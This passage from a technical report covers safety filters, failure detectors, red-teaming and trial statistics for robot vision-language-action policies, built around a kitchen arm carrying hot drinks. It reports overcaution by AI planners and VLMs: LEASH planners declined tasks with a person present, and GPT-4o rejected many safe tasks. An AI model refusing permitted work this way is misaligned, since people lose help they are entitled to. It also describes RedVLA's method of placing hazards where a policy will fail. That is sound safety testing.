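| 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | 0 |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0 | Back away at 0.2 m/s |

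An arm that follows the allowed speeds crosses the true boundary at 0.2 m/s after about 0.7 seconds and continues to within 0.1 m of the person. The mathematics still holds, but it guarantees a distance of 0.1 m instead of 0.2 m. The higher starting speed also requires braking at 1.6 m/s², which is hard enough to cause a spill.

If the team knows the largest possible error, it can subtract that error from every measured distance. With the 15 cm error of the better camera methods described earlier, a measured distance of 0.5 m would allow only 0.3 m/s, half the original speed. Subtracting a margin doesn't help when the camera fails to detect the person.

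The calculation also assumed that the person stands still. If a hand moves towards the mug at speed w, the limit becomes γ(d − 0.2) − w. When the hand is half a metre away, the arm has to stop if the hand is moving at 0.6 m/s, and retreat at 1 m/s if the hand is moving at 1.6 m/s. The arm can't safely retreat that fast while holding boiling water, so the team needs a larger starting distance or a lid on the mug.

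The filter can check each action just before the arm carries it out, using a new distance measurement. This partly solves the problem of action chunks, because the filter can still slow the remaining movements if a hand appears halfway through a chunk.

### AEGIS, a filter for VLAs

In December 2025, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a control barrier function to an existing VLA without retraining it. Their system, AEGIS, first has to work out what the arm should avoid:

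1. A VLM reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image.
3. Depth cameras convert that part of the image into points in space.
4. A program discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper.

The distance between the ellipsoids gives h. At each step, AEGIS looks for the safe action u closest to the policy's action u_VLA:

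minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −10h

If the policy's action already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 existing tasks. In half of the 32 scenarios the obstacle is near the target object, and in the other half it blocks the path. Each scenario has 50 episodes. The researchers ran the policy π0.5 with and without the filter, once with the arm limited to movements without rotation and once with its full range of movement:

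| | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free, no rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Collision-free, full movement | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, no rotation | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task success, full movement | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter made the policy safer and more successful, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object needed for the task. But with full movement, success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy then fails to recover. The kitchen team could reduce this problem by recording demonstrations that start where the filter tends to leave the arm.

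AEGIS has a proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, yet with full movement about 31% of episodes included a collision. The proof assumes that the VLM identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid completely encloses it. However, to remove stray points, the program discards the 20% farthest from the obstacle's centre, which on a mug could include the handle. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to mistakes like these and to the filter covering only the gripper, so that other parts of the arm, such as the elbow, can still hit someone.

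The average also combines very different results for different tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for eight SafeLIBERO scenarios, in which AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the scenario. The paper's own method averaged 84% on these scenarios, compared with 75% for AEGIS, but took about 50% more steps. Some of its average step counts exceed the original test's 300-step limit, so extra time may explain part of its success.

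### Guiding the policy as it chooses

Run-time guidance influences the policy's choice of action without retraining it, whereas a filter corrects the action after the policy has produced it. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) describes several forms of guidance, such as nudging a trajectory towards lower risk while the policy is still refining it, or generating several trajectories and choosing the best. Most methods combine safety and task progress into one score, so enough progress can outweigh some danger. The paper instead ranks the objectives in strict order of priority. For the kitchen arm, that would mean comparing delivery times only among trajectories that were equally good at keeping the mug away from people.

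Guidance can be slow. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) tested it on π0.5 in a simulated task where an arm moves a bottle past another bottle. The share of safe steps rose from 78% to 100%, while successes fell from 13 to 11 out of 30. But computing each action chunk took 1.345 seconds instead of 0.071, long enough for a mug moving at 0.6 m/s to travel 81 cm. The guidance also used exact information from the simulator about which movements were feasible, which wouldn't be available in a real kitchen.

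Robot developers are also trying to make the models themselves safer. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) lists safety, dexterity and reliability among the improvements in Google DeepMind's newest VLA, released in November. The company designs its models to stop when a person comes near, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 did with the humanoid, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* notes that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A kitchen team using such a model would still need to measure how close its own robot arm comes to people and add a separate filter for when the model fails to stop.

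### Danger that comes before the violation

The speed limit in the first example is cautious because it takes no account of how well the arm can brake. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works out which states will lead to a violation whatever the robot does. Engineers start with a function ℓ that is negative when the robot is already violating the constraint. They then calculate the value V of each state s:

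V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the highest V the robot can reach in the next step

V is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the robot has already violated the constraint or can no longer avoid violating it.

For the mug, the best the arm can do is brake as hard as the water allows, at 1.2 m/s². With the same minimum distance of 0.2 m and a person who stands still:

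V = d − 0.2 − v²/2.4

If the mug is 0.3 m away and approaching at 0.6 m/s, it is still 0.1 m outside the limit, but V is −0.05, so it will end up 0.05 m inside. At a distance of 0.5 m, V stays positive up to 0.85 m/s, or up to 0.64 m/s after allowing for the 0.2-second delay measured on the real arm.

The simplest filter of this kind runs the policy while V is positive and switches to the safest action just before V reaches zero. It interferes as little as possible, but an arm that suddenly switches to full braking may jerk. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes an alternative that adjusts the policy's action gradually as V approaches zero. For an arm carrying hot drinks, the gradual adjustment is better even if it makes the arm somewhat slower.

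Exact calculations become impractical when the state has many dimensions. They also need equations for how the state changes, which are simple for the distance to a person but not for water moving in a tilting mug.

### Learning to predict a spill

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the equations with a model learned from recordings. Their main example was a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if the arm slows down immediately, so a filter that waits for a visible spill acts too late.

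Their method has three learned parts. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier labels each latent state as showing a spill or not. The researchers then use reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions to estimate V and the action that best avoids a spill. This training happens entirely inside the world model, so the robot doesn't spill anything more while learning V.

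The method still needs examples of failure in its original data. The classifier learns from images labelled safe or unsafe, and the world model needs recordings of varied movements, including careless ones, to predict what those movements lead to. For one simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues used 2,000 drives with random steering and labelled every image. They didn't need expert demonstrations of recovery.

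The kitchen team could collect this data with cold water, dyed so that the camera can see spills. The arm would carry mugs at different fill levels and tilt, jerk and brake them, sometimes hard enough to spill. Someone would label the images in which water had left the mug, but wouldn't have to label the moments when a spill had become unavoidable, because the calculation of V finds those. The team can't collect data on collisions with people this way, so the distance rule would still have to cover those collisions.

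The learned filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-trained policy. On the real arm, it corrected teleoperated movements that would have emptied the bag, and it worked with bags of other colours. This is useful for a hazard that no simple equation describes, but more than a third of the failures remained. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to the training data. If those data include no mug with a loose handle, the filter may predict a safe delivery when the handle is about to come off.

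The compression can also discard information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish situations only if the encoder represents them differently. If a full mug and a half-full one have the same latent state, the filter must either treat both as full, which slows the robot needlessly when the mug is half full, or treat both as half full, which allows some spills.

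In a second paper from the same research group, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) addressed abrupt switching. They trained a smoother V, and added the ordinary policy's actions to its training data because earlier versions had learned mostly from the safest actions and misjudged the others. The arm completed tasks twice as often as with switching.

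### Alarms with a known false-alarm rate

Some failures don't cross any boundary the team has defined. A failure detector scores how unusual the rollout looks as the robot runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *ReAP* (2026) describes detectors that measure the policy's uncertainty about its actions and others that use a VLM to check whether something has gone wrong. ReAP itself predicts the risk of an action before the robot carries it out. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the policy's internal activations, on the theory that they contain early signs of failure that the images don't.

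Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold with a guarantee. The team records n successful deliveries, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To allow false alarms in at most a share α of successful deliveries, it sets the threshold at position k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee is then:

probability that a new successful delivery causes no alarm ≥ 1 − α

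With 19 deliveries and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. The reasoning is the same as for the foam-hand trials. If the new delivery is like the other 19, it has a one in 20 chance of having the highest score of the 20.

At 20 deliveries a day, a 5% false-alarm rate could mean a false alarm every day. To guarantee no more than one a month on average, the team would need to calibrate on 599 successful deliveries.

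The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit misses in the same way, the team would have to calibrate on failures. With 19 recorded spills, it could set the threshold just below the lowest score among them, and the chance of missing the next spill would be at most one in 20. This works only if the next spill resembles the recorded ones. The detector would also need to separate spills from ordinary deliveries well, or the lower threshold would cause many false alarms.

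Both guarantees require the calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A team that calibrates in daylight with its own engineers has no guarantee for a dim kitchen with children in it. The safety filter can also break this assumption by changing how the arm moves, so the team should calibrate with the filter switched on. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantees apply only on average. The detector could raise a false alarm in every delivery to one person in a wheelchair and still meet the 5% limit overall.

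*FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold change during a rollout, since some phases of a task naturally look more unusual than others. It calibrates the threshold on successful rollouts of familiar tasks and tests the detector on unfamiliar ones. The detector may still work on the unfamiliar tasks, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *Progress Probes* (2026) therefore measures how soon a detector raises the alarm as well as how often it raises false alarms. The kitchen arm needs 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop gently from 0.6 m/s, so an alarm half a second before a collision comes too late. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for testing detectors together with the action they trigger, because a detector can accurately predict a failure that it is already too late to prevent.

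Even a well-designed detector misses failures. In simulation, Zhong and colleagues reduced the share of collisions their system failed to predict from 21% to 14%. The system uses these learned predictions only to rank actions that the hard limits already permit, so a bad prediction may lead to a clumsy choice but can't make the system accept a forbidden action.

### Turning a VLM's warning into a place to avoid

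None of these methods can detect by itself that coffee is a hazard to a laptop. The VLM judge in HazardArena could stop the arm, but stopping is unnecessary if the arm can go around the laptop. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that can either stop the arm or steer it around the laptop.

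The VLM receives an image and the instruction. It can reject the task, for example if the instruction is to put a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it fills in a short form with two objects, the hazard, and a spatial relation to avoid. For moving coffee next to a laptop, the form might contain "cup", "laptop", "spill hazard" and "avoid above". The model has only five relations to choose from, so a conventional program can interpret every answer.

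The program then finds the laptop in the image and uses depth data to locate it in space. For "avoid above", it extends the laptop's shape upwards into a pillar. It smooths the pillar into a risk field, a function that is 1 at the surface of the hazardous region, lower inside and higher outside. The arm's controller checks the field at the corners and sides of a box around the cup, and bends the path when any of them gets too close to the region.

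In simulation, the method completed 81.4% of tasks safely, compared with 51.7% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. Half of the scenes in those averages contained no hazard. In the three scenes that did, the method succeeded safely about 66% of the time, compared with about 3% for ordinary avoidance, which is designed to stop the cup from hitting the laptop but not from passing over it.

The form also made the VLM, GPT-4o, less likely to reject safe tasks. When given an image of the scene, it rejected 49 of 90 safe attempts without the form and none with it. It correctly rejected all 96 attempts at dangerous tasks in every version. These totals come from repeated attempts at only a few tasks, so they don't show how the method would handle the range of requests in a home.

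The choice of VLM also affects how many hazards are missed. In a preliminary test with the form, GPT-6 missed 3.8% of the hazards, GPT-4o 7.5% and Gemini Robotics ER 2 41.5%. On a real arm, the method moved a cup past a laptop safely in all five attempts, compared with one in five for ordinary avoidance. The method also moved a raw steak safely and successfully in four of five attempts.

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used scripted paths instead of a VLA, so they didn't test how a learned policy would react when the field pushed it off course. The VLM sees the scene only once, at the start, so if someone opens a laptop halfway through the delivery, there's no pillar above it. The five relations can't express "only while the water is hot" or "only if the person is a child". The team would need to repeat the check when the scene changes and combine the field with a temperature reading.

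A VLM can also check each step of a plan before the robot starts it. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained small models to judge the risk of a proposed action given an image of the scene. In their example, watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous but moving the power strip away is not. Special training seems necessary, because none of the 11 open models they tested without it, including one with 235 billion parameters, judged the risk correctly in even half of 329 real-world scenes. Like the tests of planning models described earlier, this check doesn't cover the robot's movement itself.

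More checks may also stop the robot from helping anyone. *LEASH* (2026) adds three run-time checks to an AI model that plans a robot's actions. The checks cost only about half a cent per run, but the planners tested were already too cautious around people. Two of the tasks on the physical robot had a person present, and all but one planner declined both without moving the arm.

### When it is safe to stop

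Filters and alarms both need a fallback action for when no ordinary action is acceptable. The fallback is usually to stop. Stopping works well for a slow arm with an empty gripper and a firm base, as long as its brakes can hold it in position and it isn't pressing on anyone. If the arm has trapped a hand against the counter, holding still keeps the hand trapped, so the arm has to reduce its force or back away.

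Braking is dangerous when a robot is carrying a hot drink, because the drink can spill. While a mug decelerates at a, the drink's surface tilts until its slope equals a/g, where g is gravitational acceleration. In a mug 8 cm wide, the drink rises about half a centimetre on one side at 1.2 m/s². At 6 m/s², it rises about 2.4 cm, which is more space than most people leave below the rim.

An arm carrying a mug of water at 0.6 m/s stops within 15 cm if it brakes gently and 3 cm if it brakes hard. If a hand appears 10 cm ahead and the arm brakes gently, the mug hits the hand at about 0.35 m/s. If the arm brakes hard, it avoids the hand but throws water towards it. No filter can choose a good action at that point. The arm would have to move more slowly wherever a hand could appear suddenly, or the mug would need a lid.

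A stopped arm may still be holding a mug of hot water, and cutting the power may loosen some grippers. The mug should end up at the back of the counter, as in the refusal demonstrations, so the filter should allow a movement only if the arm could still get the mug there afterwards. Checking this is also a reachability problem, with a safe resting place as the goal.

Stopping a humanoid robot abruptly can make it fall. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a model that controls a humanoid's whole body and keeps it balanced while it steps, squats and bends. If a filter blocks the model's output in the middle of a step, it may also block the movement that was keeping the robot upright. If we treat the robot as a rigid pendulum with its weight 1 m above the floor, a centre of gravity 2 cm beyond the edge of its foot would be more than 20 cm beyond it a second later. The robot would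 then be falling and could land on the person the stop was meant to protect. The robot therefore needs a separate balance controller that can finish the step and lower the body into a stable position before the motors switch off.

Zhong and colleagues use a sequence of fallbacks. The robot first stops, then tries to reverse to its last acceptable position, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. Their sequence assumes that a safe stop is always available, so the kitchen team would have to adapt it:

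| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Empty gripper, someone reaches in | Stop and wait |
| Full hot mug, hand well ahead | Brake gently, then take the mug to the back of the counter |
| Hot mug already above someone | Keep the gripper closed and move the mug slowly away from them |
| Arm pressing on someone | Reduce the force and back off |
| Camera fails while the arm holds a mug | Brake gently, hold the mug level and call for help |

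The last response leaves a hot mug in the air, but moving it without a camera could be worse. The team can test each response with cold water and a mannequin, including what happens when the power fails. (An emergency stop on safety-rated hardware should work even if the filter's computer crashes.)

Zhong and colleagues also recommend reporting how often a robot uses its fallbacks. If the kitchen arm abandons six of its 20 deliveries a day, the household may start switching the filter off.

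## Searching for unsafe behaviour and estimating its rate

The kitchen arm now has better training and a safety filter, but it will still fail sometimes. The team needs different tests to learn how it fails and how often. A tester looking for failures makes the scene as awkward as possible, and a single spill is a useful result. Estimating the failure rate requires scenes that are representative of household use, so most trials will be uneventful.

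### Unsafe behaviour in simulated benchmarks

Searching for failures takes the fewest resources in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the tasks from two simulated benchmarks that score only success, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), without adding new ones. It checks every rollout against safety rules written in signal temporal logic. The rules include limits of 200 N on contact force, 5 mm on the movement of objects the robot should leave alone, and 15° on the tilt of a carried object that might spill.

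Fifteen of the policies completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks but broke at least one rule in 18–28% of rollouts. On the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful rollouts broke a rule, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there (81.9%) but ranked sixth of nine for safety and broke a rule in half of its rollouts.

These percentages depend heavily on the limits. The average share of safe kitchen rollouts was 49% with the force limit at 200 N, 26% at 100 N and 77% at 500 N. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful rollout, so the task or the rule may need changing rather than the policies.

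The simulated scenes contain no people, heat or liquid. Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real, low-cost arm. Its policy, like the kitchen arm's, had learned from 200 teleoperated demonstrations. The arm put groceries in a box in 26 of 40 attempts. In four of those 26, the object slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box. If the object had been a mug of tea instead of a packet of butter, it could have spilled in those four attempts.

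Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, cover more kinds of hazard. Their 13 categories include heat, restricted areas, actions in the wrong order, ambiguous instructions and poor lighting. (Two of the 13 concern deliberate attacks.) They built 66 hazardous scenarios and sorted every rollout into one of four outcomes. These are the results for the strongest and weakest of the four policies they compared in full:

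| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT failed more often, and more than half of its failures were dangerous. Both policies did worst in scenarios involving heat. Rearranging the scene or degrading the camera images also made policies less safe, but rewording the instruction in ordinary ways made little difference. The kitchen team should therefore start its own search with hot objects, cluttered counters and bad light.

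A policy trained only on safe demonstrations can still behave unsafely. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations, which a motion planner generated and people screened. Each test rollout ended at the first violation. The best policy overall, π0.5, completed 35–89% of rollouts without a violation, depending on the type of task and its difficulty.

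In the hardest version of a task where the arm has to move around a person's hand, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of rollouts after training on 50 demonstrations per task, and in 10.0% after training on 500. That is 19 collisions against 15, in about 150 rollouts each, so the difference could be chance, but ten times as much clean data didn't solve the problem. The planner, which had exact information about the scene, never collided.

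*SafeManip* (2026) reports violations in 29–42% of kitchen rollouts. It also divides the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. Suppose the kitchen arm makes 1,000 deliveries, someone reaches across its path in one of them, and the arm hits that person's hand. The hazard rate is 0.1% per delivery but 100% per reach. The per-reach rate is much more useful for deciding whether the arm is safe around people.

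### Putting a hazard where the robot will meet it

A benchmark's hazards stay where its designers put them, so a policy may pass by luck. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, move the hazard until the policy fails. The name comes from red teaming, the practice of deliberately looking for a system's failures. RedVLA leaves the instruction and the camera images alone and only adds an ordinary object, such as a knife or a glass, to the scene:

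1. The policy does the task in a harmless scene while a program records the gripper's path.
2. The program marks the places where the gripper travels, grasps things or moves back and forth, and puts the risky object in one of them.
3. The researchers check that a violation is possible and that the robot could still do the task safely.
4. The policy runs again. If nothing goes wrong, the program moves the object closer to the gripper's path and repeats the run, up to ten times.

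For a collision, the program finds the point x* on the path that came closest to the object's position p, and moves the object towards it:

new p = p + α · (x* − p) / ‖x* − p‖

The step α is normally 1 cm, but the program halves it if the move would push the object into something else. If the gripper would pass 3 cm from the side of a wineglass, about three moves put the glass in its way, and a policy that doesn't react to the glass will knock it over.

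Zhang and colleagues tried this on six policies. The first placement alone caused violations in 38.7–57.0% of rollouts, depending on the policy, and adjusting the placement raised the range to 64.9–95.5%. They also tested a real arm, putting a knife on the target object and cups along the arm's path. The arm had completed over 90% of the same tasks without these objects, but with them it grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

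More capable policies did worse in these tests. OpenVLA-OFT completes far more harmless tasks than the older OpenVLA, but its violation rate was 90.5%, compared with 64.9% for OpenVLA. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable policies were also safer. Both results make sense because a clumsy policy knocks into things all over the scene but may never reach the spot where RedVLA has put the knife, while a capable policy goes straight there.

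Zhang and colleagues also used the failures to train a detector that stops the robot when it predicts a violation. This cut the violation rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks the detector had trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new tasks. The kitchen team could do the same, and should replay every scene that has caused a failure whenever it changes the policy.

### Why a search doesn't give a rate

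Suppose the kitchen arm reacts to every hand except one that comes from behind the kettle. A search for failures would soon find this case, and the arm would hit the hand every time. If one delivery in 1,000 includes a reach, and one reach in 50 comes from behind the kettle, this failure would happen once in 50,000 deliveries, or about once in seven years at 20 deliveries a day. The 100% failure rate from the search is correct, but only for a scene selected because the arm fails in it.

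Hazardous scenes can contribute to an estimate if the team knows how much more common it has made them. The method is importance sampling, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies to failure probabilities. Each trial gets a weight:

weight = probability of the scene in real use / probability of the scene in the test

estimated hazard rate = (sum of the weights of trials with a violation) / (number of trials)

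If half of the simulated deliveries include a reach, compared with one in 1,000 real ones, each simulated delivery with a reach has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Fifty collisions in 1,000 simulated deliveries, all during reaches, would give an estimated real collision rate of 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000 deliveries.

RedVLA's results have no such weights, because its program keeps moving the object until something goes wrong. The kitchen team's weighted estimate would still be a rate for the simulator, so the team has to run the real arm to find the real arm's rate.

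### What 100 clean trials mean

Suppose the arm violates a constraint in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, the arm would get through 100 trials cleanly only 0.6% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence that the rate is lower than that. If p were 1%, it would do so 37% of the time, so the same result can't rule out 1%. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

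(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean trials | The hazard rate could still be | Violations in 100 days, at 20 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 278 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 116 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 59 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
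| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

So after 100 perfect deliveries, the team can't rule out a violation every other day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 33 days of continuous testing at 95 seconds per trial. Most robot tests are far smaller. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), researchers are often limited to 10–60 trials. Even if nothing goes wrong, the upper bound on the violation rate is then 26% for 10 trials and 4.9% for 60.

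The 95% means that teams who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular arm is safe enough, which would also depend on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

A proof can reduce the number of trials needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes how to do this for software by proving that most cases are safe and testing only the rest. Suppose an engineer proves that the filter prevents collisions unless something blocks the camera, which happens in 1% of deliveries. The overall collision rate is then 1% of the rate in blocked deliveries. To show that the overall rate is below one in 10,000, the team needs to show that the rate in blocked deliveries is below 1%. That takes about 300 collision-free trials with the camera blocked, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones. This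 works only if the proof holds for the physical arm and the 1% figure is right.

### When a few trials go wrong

The same reasoning works when the count isn't zero. If k of n trials had a violation, the exact bound u, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate at which k or fewer violations would happen only 5% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives the formula:

Σᵢ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

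C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials go wrong. With k = 0 the formula reduces to the one for clean trials.

After Chen and colleagues added refusal demonstrations, their real robot arm completed hazardous tasks in two of 500 unsafe trials. The observed rate is 0.4%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.25%, about three times as high. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 1.44%. Fan and colleagues' real arm had four unsafe successes in 40 attempts, an observed rate of 10% with a one-sided upper bound of 21.4%.

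The calculation treats the 500 trials as independent, but they were five instructions repeated 100 times each, so the bound doesn't apply to other instructions.

### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated trials take little effort to run, but pooling them directly with real ones would carry the simulator's errors into the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for those errors with a method called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few accurate measurements.

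The team runs n trials on the real robot and recreates each one in simulation. It then runs N more trials in simulation only. If Y is a real score and f is the simulated score for the same scene, one version of the estimate is:

estimate = (average of f over the N extra trials) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

The first part comes from many trials but may be biased, so the second part measures the bias and removes it. If the simulator is 10 points too optimistic on average, the pairs will tend to show this, and the correction subtracts it.

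In one experiment, a policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, and averaged five real attempts per object. For a typical set of 60 objects, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. On 700 additional simulated objects, it was 0.174. This gives:

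0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232

The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.70. The real scores had a variance of 0.104, but the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of only 0.054, because objects that were hard in reality were usually hard in simulation too. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by n:

- real trials only: √(0.104/60) ≈ 0.042
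- with simulation: √(0.054/60) ≈ 0.030, plus a small amount for the error in the 700 extra scores

By this measure, matching 60 real objects with simulation would take about 116 without it. The actual saving was smaller because Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals, which hold for any sample size. Simulation narrowed their 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved a little over 25% of the real trials. With the policy π0 and a correlation of 0.59, the saving was a little over 20%.

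In another test of π0, simulation made the estimate worse. The real robot was nearly perfect, with an average score of 0.983, and the correlation between simulated and real scores was about zero. The differences between them had a variance of 0.029, about twice that of the real scores alone (0.014). There is little variation for a simulator to predict when a robot almost always does the same thing.

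(*X4Val* (2026) extends this kind of method to cases where real and simulated trials don't match one to one, but it also needs simulated data that helps to predict the real results.)

### Hazards the simulator misses

Rare hazards are the worst case for this method. A real violation either also happens in the matching simulated trial or it doesn't, so:

real hazard rate ≤ simulated hazard rate + share of trials where the arm fails and the simulator doesn't

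More simulation gives a more precise estimate of the violation rate in simulation, but only paired trials, which run the same delivery in simulation and on the physical robot, can measure how often the simulation misses a real violation. If 100 pairs contain no missed violation, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), and a million extra simulated deliveries wouldn't lower that bound.

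The kitchen simulator treats the water in the mug as a solid block, so its spill score f is always zero. Each difference Y − f then equals the real result Y, and the estimate is the average of the real trials, so the team would have gained nothing from simulating. If it had looked only at the simulated trials, it would have concluded that the arm never spills.

SureSim is more useful for quantities that vary in every trial, such as how close the mug comes to a hand. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar advantage in comparing policies, where establishing a difference can take 18 trials with a continuous score instead of 80 with pass-or-fail results. The team could use distances to compare two settings of the filter, but they would still need to count collisions, because two settings with the same average distance can have very different collision rates.

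### What changes the count

All these bounds assume that trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this condition in simulation by resetting everything at random before each episode. Independence is harder to achieve in a kitchen, where, as *Physical AI* notes, trials may share a set-up or an operator. Suppose the team runs ten trials a day for ten days, and daily changes in the camera's calibration give same-day results a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 100 trials then count as about 36 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3% to roughly 8%.

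Counting every flag from a safety monitor can also overstate the number of incidents. In *Alpha* (2026), a monitor raised 124 flags during a set of simulated tests, but they came from two incidents that each lasted hundreds of time steps. If the kitchen arm presses on a hand for two seconds, the team should count one violation and record the duration separately.

Stopping a test after a violation and starting again can make an unsafe arm look safe. An arm with a true hazard rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 trials without a violation. Suppose the team blames each violation on a loose cable, discards the results and restarts. With up to five attempts, the chance of a clean run rises to about 22%. The team therefore has to report every attempt, including any it considers practice. *Alpha* accounts for all 169 of its pilot attempts for this reason. Some statistical tests allow a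 team to check the results after each trial and stop when they are clear, but the team has to choose the test before it starts.

Graders may disagree about whether a trial contained a violation. If one grader counts one violation in 100 trials and another counts three, the 95% upper bounds on the violation rate are 4.7% and 7.6%. Graders can also miss violations. If they notice only 70% of them, the bound after 100 trials with no recorded violations rises from 2.95% to 2.95%/0.7, or 4.2%. One author graded all of Fan and colleagues' real trials, so nobody knows how often a second grader would have disagreed. *Learning to Assist* (2026) counts a handover collision whenever the robot touches an outstretched hand, a precise definition that leaves less room for disagreement than "unsafe handover".

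If the team updates the policy after 60 clean trials and then runs 40 more, the bound for the new policy is 7.2%, because only the last 40 trials tested it. Changing the filter threshold, camera position or gripper pads can have the same effect as changing the policy.

### Planning the kitchen arm's 100 trials

Run in full, the tests suggested so far would use up 80 of the 100 trials: 40 with the mannequins and two rounds of 20 with the foam hand. That would leave 20 for the finished arm, and a bound of 13.9% even if all of them were clean. The earlier trials can't make up the difference, because the training and the filter have changed the arm since. The team should therefore shrink them:

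| Trials | Purpose | Counts towards the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Five pairs of handovers to an adult and a child mannequin | No |
| 20 | Foam-hand trials, ten to correct the simulator and ten to set its safety margin | No |
| 10 | The worst scenes from the simulated search, on the real arm | No |
| 60 | Random reaches across the path of the finished arm | Yes |

Setting the simulator's margin from only ten trials raises the chance that the next error exceeds it from one in 21 to one in 11. Some other checks don't require the arm to move. For example, the team can show the camera software thousands of photographs to find out how often it mistakes a child for an adult.

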